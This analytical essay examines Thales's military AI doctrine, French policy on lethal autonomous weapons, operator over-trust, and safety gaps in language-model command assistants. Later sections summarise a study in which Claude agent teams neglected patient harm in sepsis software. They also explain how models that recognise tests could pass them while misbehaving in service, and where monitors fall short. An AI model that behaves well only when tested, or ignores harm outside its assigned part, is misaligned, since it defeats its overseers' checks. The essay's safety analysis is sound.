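In 2018 the French defence ministry gave Dassault Aviation and Thales a study programme called Man-Machine Teaming, to explore AI for future combat aircraft, including cockpit assistants and smarter sensors. That November, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), then a coalition of 85 organisations in 48 countries, urged France to support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

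The objection to such programmes is that they produce most of the parts of an autonomous weapon, even if nobody intends to combine them. An aircraft that can fly to an area, search it and identify targets by itself lacks only permission to fire. Slijper calls the move from autonomously identifying targets to autonomously destroying them "a small step that could be achieved with existing technology".

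The usual reply is that a system can fly or sense autonomously without firing autonomously. PAX accepts part of this, since it doesn't regard automatic take-off, navigation or refuelling as a problem in itself. French doctrine also supports the distinction. *Deus ex machina* (de Rochegonde, 2022) explains that the doctrine rates the automation of each function separately, from navigation and observation to aiming the weapon, advising on whether to fire and deciding to fire. Separate ratings are more informative than a single level for the whole system, because a drone could be at level 4 for navigation and level 0 for firing, and an average of 2 would describe neither function.

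The reply correctly describes what an aircraft does today, but it doesn't address how easily somebody could change that. If only a software setting prevents the aircraft from firing by itself, a government at war could change the setting within hours. The barrier is stronger if the weapon won't arm without a coded signal from a human operator, and stronger still if engineers build that requirement into the hardware. The 2025 agreement between Dassault and cortAIx on "controlled and supervised AI" doesn't specify a barrier of either kind.

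Thales's scientific director, Pierre Fossier, told a French parliamentary inquiry that building a crude autonomous weapon takes only limited means (Pribetich, 2026, *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (n° 2748)*).

### Where France draws the line

France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it calls SALA, but accepts lethal weapons with some autonomy, which it calls SALIA. A SALA could change its own rules of use or attack without human approval. A SALIA works within a strict framework, in situations its users have planned for, and a person makes the final decision to engage.

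The distinction comes from the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021). The committee, which advises the defence minister, pointed out that armed forces have long used automatic devices on land, at sea and in the air. It associated the idea of an autonomous weapon with a technological and ethical break from these devices. A year earlier, two members of parliament had reported to the Assemblée nationale that a fully autonomous lethal weapon was of no operational interest to the French forces, since every weapon must fit into a chain of command. They also expected lethal weapons with more autonomy to appear soon.

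On Thales's scales, a weapon that rewrites its own rules would be at adaptability level 3, and one that attacks without approval would be at autonomy level 4. Level 3 autonomy is harder to judge. If an operator turns on a battery's automatic mode and it then fires at four missiles, the operator has arguably made the final decision, but without deciding on any of the four targets. This question is not new. Pribetich notes that some air-defence systems have had highly automated modes for years because the threat leaves so little time.

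He also thinks the French line is too formal and too easy to get round. Governments could build weapons just below the threshold and keep the ability to make them more autonomous quickly in a war. He cautiously compares this with thresholds in nuclear technology. Human approval could also become a formality if software has already done nearly all the work of identifying and ranking targets.

The ethics committee's opinion of January 2025 dealt with military AI more broadly and, according to Vie publique, contains nine principles and twelve recommendations. One principle is that researchers must be free to work responsibly, and supporters of this approach want to regulate how forces use AI rather than research on it. There is a reasonable case for this, since France can hardly defend itself against autonomous weapons that its engineers don't understand. But it would also let a manufacturer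 such as Thales develop and test a fully autonomous firing function as research while remaining within French doctrine. Thales's 2019 statement to PAX that it was not researching such weapons was stricter, but described only what the company was doing at the time.

The European Defence Agency's white paper on trustworthy AI in defence, known as TAID, followed in May 2025. Like the committee's opinions, it is non-binding guidance. In June 2026 the Assemblée nationale's European affairs committee adopted a resolution asking for a "public and transparent" clarification of France's position on autonomy in lethal weapons. Any uncertainty about that position is inconvenient for Thales, which needs to know what its largest customer will accept.

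International rules may eventually settle some of these questions. Assemblée nationale records show that France voted for a UN resolution on lethal autonomous weapons put forward by Austria and other countries in 2024. In May 2025, a UN expert group presented a working text with options for banning, regulating and controlling such weapons. The group works under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons whose members seek consensus, so a few opponents can delay a treaty. When Pribetich reported in June 2026, governments had not opened formal negotiations on a binding treaty, and several military powers opposed them.

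A treaty's effect will depend largely on how it defines an autonomous weapon. According to Pribetich, the UN expert group has described one as a weapon that can select and engage a target without a human user intervening in those tasks. If turning on an automatic mode counts as intervening, a treaty may hardly affect missile defence. If it doesn't, the treaty could cover systems that armies have used for decades, and governments would probably insist on an exemption for missile defence.

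### How much the operator really decides

The whole French position and most of Thales's promise depend on a person making a real decision. Thales says it keeps a human in the loop for its satellite sensors to prevent errors in the AI's processing, especially when the enemy uses decoys or before anyone opens fire. Thales's *Intelligence Artificielle pour les centres de commandements et contrôle* (2026) describes AI as an assistant that supports commanders without replacing them.

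People often rely on such assistants too much. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Volunteers with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

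The volunteers were not soldiers, and no lives depended on their answers, but the same thing can happen in war. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

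A person controlled that battery in every sense Thales uses. The crew could have refused to fire, and a commander could have switched the battery off. The Franco-Italian SAMP/T NG, which Thales helps build, does a similar job, so its crews will face similar decisions.

A simple calculation shows why better software doesn't always solve the problem. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and *c* is the share of wrong ones that operators reject, the share of all recommendations that are wrong and go ahead anyway is:

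*e* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose 2% of an early version's recommendations are wrong, and operators, who have learned to be suspicious, reject 90% of the wrong ones. Two in every 1,000 recommendations are then wrong and go ahead. A new version is wrong only 1% of the time, but operators see so few mistakes that they stop looking carefully and reject only 20% of the wrong recommendations. Now eight in every 1,000 are wrong and go ahead, so four times as many mistakes reach a weapon even though the software makes half as many. These figures are invented, and a real drop in vigilance might be smaller. But however large the drop, a supplier that measures only the software's accuracy would report an improvement.

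Workload makes careful checking harder. With nineteen machines and three operators, each operator oversees just over six. If every machine needs one decision a minute, that leaves less than ten seconds per decision. Thales also reports that at a NATO exercise in October 2023, ten operators using its ANTICIPE command assistant rivalled a headquarters of 1,000 people. Much of the work in a large headquarters is probably copying and reformatting that people don't need to do. But some staff also read reports and notice things that look wrong, and ten people can't do all of that checking.

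Pribetich suggests judging human control by how much information and time operators have, how predictable the system is, and whether they can in practice stop or change its actions. Thales's products differ a lot by these criteria. A pilot with a TALIOS pod often has minutes to check the image of a possible target. An operator with six drones has less time and may lose contact with some of them. The crew of a missile battery under heavy attack may have a few seconds to assess a symbol on a screen.

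Thales could measure this in its own simulators. It could insert friendly aircraft that the software wrongly marks as hostile and record how many crews refuse to shoot at, first with a minute to decide and then with ten seconds. If crews catch most of the mistakes in a minute but hardly any in ten seconds, the safety case for the faster mode shouldn't count the operator as a safeguard. The software would then have to meet the safety requirements without human checks, or the battery could fire only in areas that commanders have cleared of friendly and civilian aircraft.

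The results would also show how to use the time that AI saves. The faster TALIOS search gives Rafale crews more control over what they attack if they spend the minutes saved examining each target more closely. If commanders use those minutes to assign more targets, crews will have no more time to check each one than before.

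## How far the doctrine reaches beyond robustness and validation

Simulator trials could show how often crews catch the software's mistakes, but some dangers involve no mistake that a crew could catch. The software may do exactly what its buyer ordered, or it may behave well only during testing. Thales covers noise, attacks and unusual conditions thoroughly in its papers but hardly mentions these other dangers.

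### Ten hazards

The table sorts ten hazards by how fully Thales has addressed them in public. "Process" means Thales describes steps an engineer could follow, "principle" means it states an aim without such steps, and "absent" means it does neither. A published process may still work badly, and Thales may have processes it hasn't published.

| Hazard | Mark | What Thales has published |
|---|---|---|
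| Sensor noise | Process | Robustness requirements with pass marks, and tests on unusual cases |
| Conditions outside the ODD | Process | A written domain, a monitor and a fallback |
| Attack | Process | Trial attacks by the AI Friendly Hackers |
| Data leakage | Process | Trial extraction of training data, and training methods that hide the data |
| Operator over-trust | Process, partly experimental | Risk analysis of how people and machines interact |
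| A wrong requirement | Process | Reviews that trace each requirement to a higher-level one |
| Harmful use by a customer | Principle | Proportionality and "do no harm" |
| Agents acting together | Principle, with an outline of a process for drone swarms | Coordinated monitoring of swarms, and a call to supervise agents more closely |
| A model that behaves differently in tests than in service | Absent, except for planted backdoors | A tool that looks for backdoors |
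| Catastrophe from highly capable general systems | Absent | Only a general rule that riskier systems need stronger safety measures |

Some of the processes are unfinished. Thales' *Artificial Intelligence for command and control centers* (2026) describes a network trained only on cats and dogs that is shown an elephant. The network's last step, the softmax function, has to divide 100% between the two labels, so it may report "cat" with 80% confidence when the right figure would be zero. Thales is working on a score that falls as an input gets further from the training data. It wants the score to work without access to those data, which would help when they are classified but makes the distance harder to estimate. One of its confidence tools, SCIO, is on GitHub, where outsiders can try it.

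To address over-trust, Thales recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an established risk-analysis method. Engineers draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and ask how each command could cause harm if somebody gives it wrongly, withholds it or gives it at the wrong moment. In a command post, they might find that an officer can approve a strike just before a corrected radar track arrives. The method suits AI because it can find accidents in which every part works as designed. Thales calls STPA only part of the solution and would like to measure the soldier's stress or mental load as well, perhaps with a brain-computer interface. It also mentions French and NATO projects on software that warns when an operator delegates too readily, but describes this work as exploratory.

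### Why narrow systems avoid many alignment problems

There is a good argument that Thales doesn't need to worry about hidden goals in most of its products. A radar classifier labels an echo as a bird, drone or helicopter, but doesn't choose what happens next. If its weights are fixed, the network in service is the one engineers tested, which they can confirm by comparing the two networks' files. Operators can check its written operating domain to see when to rely on it.

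Such a network can still learn the wrong cue, like the lion detector that learned to recognise the savannah. But it cannot pursue a goal over several steps, hide that goal from an examiner or resist a shutdown. An engineer's time would be better spent photographing tanks under branches than looking for deception in the network. The same is true of most of the sonar, camera and radar software that Thales sells.

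The argument is weaker for software that learns by trial and error. Thales explains in its 2024 paper that such a system improves its strategy according to an evaluation function, which may be as simple as the points scored in a game. Suppose engineers reward a ship's route planner for short voyages and penalise it for collisions. It may learn to cut across other ships' paths, because they will swerve to avoid it and it will not be penalised. The planner has then learned something its designers didn't want, even though its task is narrow and its weights are fixed. They would probably notice if they watched whole voyages instead of only reading the scores.

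### Language models in command systems

Thales is also moving into products with much wider tasks. MINDS, its system for analysing intelligence images, uses a language model to help write reports to NATO standards. Thales says this cuts reporting time from 30 minutes to 10. HexaForce uses AI to analyse terrain, assemble situation reports and translate orders between the message formats of allied armies. Thales and the CEA want generative AI at every stage from sensing to decision support, according to their 2024 release on Business Wire.

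The GenAI4MCS (Generative AI for Mission Critical Systems) project goes further because its software can act as well as write. In the design Thales published in 2024, an officer types a request and the software adds relevant operational data. A language model then writes a response and queries for Thales's own tools and models. The software checks the results against the data and returns an answer and commands for other Thales applications.

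Suppose the officer asks which bridges can carry a tank battalion. The model might query a map database, list four bridges and send a command that marks them on everyone's map. If it invented one of them, everyone's map now shows a bridge that doesn't exist. Thales acknowledges that language models can produce fluent text that is completely wrong, and lists verifying and validating their output as part of the main challenge.

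The argument for narrow systems depends on a limited task, fixed weights and a written domain, and these conditions hold less well for an assistant like this. Its task is whatever an officer types, and Thales itself names natural language as an example of a domain with too many dimensions to define easily. Fixed weights guarantee less than they do in a radar, because the assistant's answer also depends on the documents the software adds to the request. A new intelligence report can therefore change what the assistant recommends even if the model is unchanged.

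A model's weights may also change after deployment. In its command-and-control paper, Thales argues that the war in Ukraine moves too fast for the old routine of sending a model back to the factory for an update. It wants command systems to include a workshop where staff can retrain, check and deploy models, at headquarters or in the field. The work needs a data scientist, a cybersecurity expert who looks for poisoned data, a model scientist and a user who judges the result. The division of labour is sensible, but none of the four has to be independent of the unit waiting for the update. Thales expects the defence ministry's approval process to adapt, but doesn't say how.

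Thales is also inconsistent about how much initiative it wants from this software. In the same paper, it writes that the AI stays behind a button and "does not think tactically, take initiative, or simulate human intuition". Yet the paper also describes software that infers the enemy's intentions and proposes orders in response, and a system with AI agents dedicated to its various functions. Thales departs further from the idea of AI behind a button in its announcement of a partnership with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, where it defines agentic AI as able to operate autonomously and to support decisions by "proactively recommending or executing courses of action".

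Restricting an agent's permissions could resolve much of this. An agent that can read maps but can't send orders does limited damage when it goes wrong, however much initiative it takes. Thales promised in 2024 to define authorised actions and access to sensitive data for any critical system in which people work with intelligent machines. It hasn't published a list of these permissions for GenAI4MCS.

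### When every agent does only its own job

AI agents can behave worse in a team than one of them would alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared teams with single agents using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A single agent did the whole job, while in the team a manager agent split it into eight parts and gave each to a different programmer agent.

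Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to find at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people, which already gives an average cost of:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and money, and the researchers measured which they favoured, using about 30 runs for most combinations of model and set-up. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the agent team's software found 59 percentage points fewer of the 28 sepsis cases than the single agent's software did, which means it missed 16 or 17 more patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

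On the second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A buyer couldn't have predicted a model's result on one task from its result on the other. For Thales, an agent team's good record in ship maintenance would therefore be poor evidence of how the same model would behave in a targeting cell.

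To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to try out the finished software on real data, less likely to discover harm and less likely to fix it when they did. They mostly kept to their own part of the job. In the sepsis task, the single agent's average advantage over the team across the five models fell from 24 points to 4 once the researchers adjusted for these behaviours. The link was weaker in the news task.

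Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was for the manager to write down the safety goals for the whole system and put one programmer agent in charge of meeting them, with the power to change anybody's work. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent.

The tasks were civilian, the researchers had made their goals impossible to reconcile, and only Claude models took part. The result is still awkward for Thales, which wants "a specialized, discreet, and efficient assistant that stays in its place", because the problem in the sepsis teams was agents that stayed in their place.

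In Thales's planned software for analysing the battlefield, one stage detects tanks, the next groups them into platoons, and another infers what the enemy intends. If each stage is right 95% of the time when the stage before it was right, the whole chain is right only about 86% of the time (0.95³). The stages Thales describes use statistical methods rather than language models, so they wouldn't shirk responsibility as the sepsis agents did. But each stage could still pass its own test without anyone checking whether the tanks are inflatable decoys.

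Thales has reasonable answers to this. The V-cycle ends with tests of the complete system, which should expose errors that build up between components, and STPA looks specifically for dangerous interactions. In the January 2026 paper, Thales also says that the monitors in a drone swarm have to coordinate to keep the whole swarm safe as well as each drone. In a command post, the commander is the obvious safety lead because they have authority over the whole chain. But a commander who sees only the final recommendation can't do that job, so somebody also needs time and access to check the earlier stages.

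### The CSIA programme

Engineering methods for generative AI are still at an early stage. In June 2026 the French research institute SystemX launched CSIA, a project whose French name means "trust in AI systems". It extends the methods of the Confiance.ai programme, which left out generative AI, to generative and hybrid AI. According to SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026), the project will last 48 months. The industrial partners are Thales, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and two smaller companies, and the academic partners include ONERA, the French aerospace research centre.

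The partners plan to try their methods on about ten cases, and SystemX has described three. The first is a chatbot that answers questions about past flights, built mainly to demonstrate and evaluate how trustworthy such a system is. It is a good first case because the database contains the right answers, such as how many flights landed after midnight in March, so engineers can ask the chatbot thousands of questions and count its mistakes. The second helps air traffic controllers sequence arrivals and departures. The third plans ship routes and learns by trial and error, so the partners will have to deal with loopholes such as routes that cut across other ships.

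A chatbot that reports on the past is much easier to test than an agent that proposes an attack, because nobody has a database of the right attacks. SystemX doesn't mention agents in its announcement. Timing is also a problem, because CSIA runs until mid-2030, but Thales was already listing HexaForce as an available product in June 2026, and Thales' *AI on the front line* reports that tests of a new generation of AI-based command systems are starting this year. Some of CSIA's results should arrive before 2030, but until they do, Thales and its customers have to rely on methods designed mainly for other kinds of AI.

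One planned tool is a technical way to state a system's "intended purpose". SystemX's *IA industrielle et responsable* (2026), the French version of the announcement, takes the term from the AI Act, where it means the use that a provider sets out in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. For an assistant with no clear domain, a stated purpose may be the best available substitute for one. Evaluators can test an assistant against a purpose such as "summarises reports for intelligence officers and never proposes targets".

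### A valid system can still do harm

In its June 2026 paper, Thales adopts the ISO definition of validation, which requires a developer to show by objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a particular use. Validity in this sense depends entirely on those requirements, and a precisely defined purpose isn't necessarily a good one.

A Thales tool called MYRIAD shows how preferences become requirements. It turns a decision-maker's choices between conflicting aims into a scoring model. The company's own example is whether to keep two drones in reserve or finish a mission 30 minutes sooner. Imagine two armies that use a similar but simpler tool, a plain weighted sum, to compare times for an attack on a depot:

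| Time of attack | Military value | Protection of civilians | Score for army A (weights 0.9 and 0.1) | Score for army B (weights 0.5 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Night | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The software tells army A to attack at noon, when more civilians are nearby, and army B to attack at night. It is valid for both because it does everything each army asked and nothing else. It could also be robust, explainable and secure.

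If army A meant to protect civilians and somebody entered the wrong weight, the requirement is wrong. Thales might catch the error, because engineers review the requirements and trace them back to sources such as the concept of operations, the regulations and the risk analyses. If army A intended those weights, however, the requirements will match their sources and the review will find no error.

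Thales defines use cases with the customer, which helps prevent misunderstandings but does little to stop deliberate misuse. The June 2026 paper includes a UNESCO principle that the use of AI must not go beyond what is necessary for a legitimate aim. Thales doesn't explain who decides whether an aim is legitimate, or what it would do if a customer changed the weights after delivery. The main outside check is an export licence, which the government grants before anyone has used the product.

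Solving the alignment problem wouldn't help here either, at least if alignment means doing what designers and users intend, since army A's software already does that. Thales could set a minimum weight for civilian protection that customers can't lower, or keep a record of every change for investigators. Many armies would refuse equipment whose maker can overrule them, and Sadek's view that Thales shouldn't decide what is ethical is also some reason against a minimum. But a tamper-proof record wouldn't let Thales overrule anyone, and it would help a court establish who chose the weights.

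### Tests that a model can recognise

Validation also assumes that a system behaves in service as it did in its tests. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that can do this might behave well only in tests, which would make a pass much weaker evidence of how it will behave in service.

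Suppose that 10% of the models a buyer considers would misbehave in service, and that a set of tests catches 95% of those as long as they don't recognise it. Good models always pass. The chance that a model which has passed is a bad one is then:

0.10 × 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.6%

Now suppose that a bad model recognises the tests 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. It passes with a probability of 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.81, and the chance becomes:

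0.10 × 0.81 / (0.10 × 0.81 + 0.90) ≈ 8%

The buyer has paid for the same tests but learned little from them. More tests of the same kind may not help, because the model can recognise them by the same signs. The rule that *n* tests without a failure put the error rate below about 3/*n* also fails, because it assumes that test conditions resemble those in service.

There is little risk that a radar classifier will recognise a test and behave better during it. A classifier with a planted backdoor can also pass every ordinary test, but Thales has a tool that looks for backdoors. The risk is greater for a language model in a command post, because military exercises are full of clues that they are exercises, such as invented countries and messages headed "exercise". A model could do well at a NATO exercise partly because it had recognised it as one.

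Thales doesn't discuss this possibility in its papers on trustworthy AI, but some of its methods would help. Katarzyna Kapusta, who leads the AI Friendly Hackers, suggests in Thales's article on command systems that engineers defend against attackers by monitoring an AI's behaviour against predefined rules. This would work equally well on a model that misbehaves by itself. A monitor can easily detect an agent opening a file it has no right to read, but it is much less likely to detect advice that is slightly worse in service than in tests. Engineers could check for this by replaying real past operations with every sign of a test removed, then comparing the model's advice with what it gave in exercises.

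### Human intent and catastrophic risk

Thales comes closest to the language of alignment in the closing remarks of its June 2026 paper, where it calls for enhanced supervision to keep AI agents "aligned with human intent and societal values". It makes designers responsible for defining the need, the limits and the possible uses, and users responsible for controlling the conditions of use.

Thales names the problem in these few lines but proposes no method for solving it. Supervision is a reasonable start for agents that order spare parts, but it is harder in a headquarters that plans 1,000 target missions a day. Thales also reports Thomas Delavallade's warning that people check less as agents become more capable. "Human intent" and "societal values" can conflict, as they do in army A, and Thales doesn't say which should prevail.

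Thales's leaders have said little publicly about existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently deprive it of control over its future. The clearest statement is still Erman's 2019 remark to AIN that AI was no threat to humanity. Caine's best-known warning is about killer robots, while Sadek and Mattioli have concentrated on explanation and proof. In the June 2026 paper, Thales repeats the European Commission's advice to develop and test safety measures proactively where a system is likely to pose particularly high risks. That advice could apply to a catastrophe, but Thales doesn't mention one.

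The International AI Safety Report has almost the opposite emphasis to Thales's doctrine. It covers general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, and groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include loss of control as well as ordinary unreliability. Thales's doctrine is strong on unreliability and, through the company's security business, on attacks by other people. It offers little on loss of control, or on how malicious users could exploit a model. But a radar engineer would learn much more from Thales's W-shaped process than from a review of general-purpose AI.

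This division of labour made sense while Thales built only narrow systems. Thales still doesn't compete with the companies that train the most capable general models, and nobody would expect it to run their tests for weapons knowledge. But the June paper explicitly covers general-purpose models, and Thales now installs language models in military systems. Its German branch also plans work on autonomous cyber-defence and agent-based penetration testing, in which software agents are designed to find ways into a network, a dangerous capability.

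Thales and its customers decide which systems such a model can access. A very capable model that can only draft reports could still mislead a commander, but one that can send commands to a missile battery could start a war. Thales could address much of this risk without taking a position on human extinction. For example, it could publish a rule that no language model in its products may send a firing command, which an engineer could check by inspecting the wiring.
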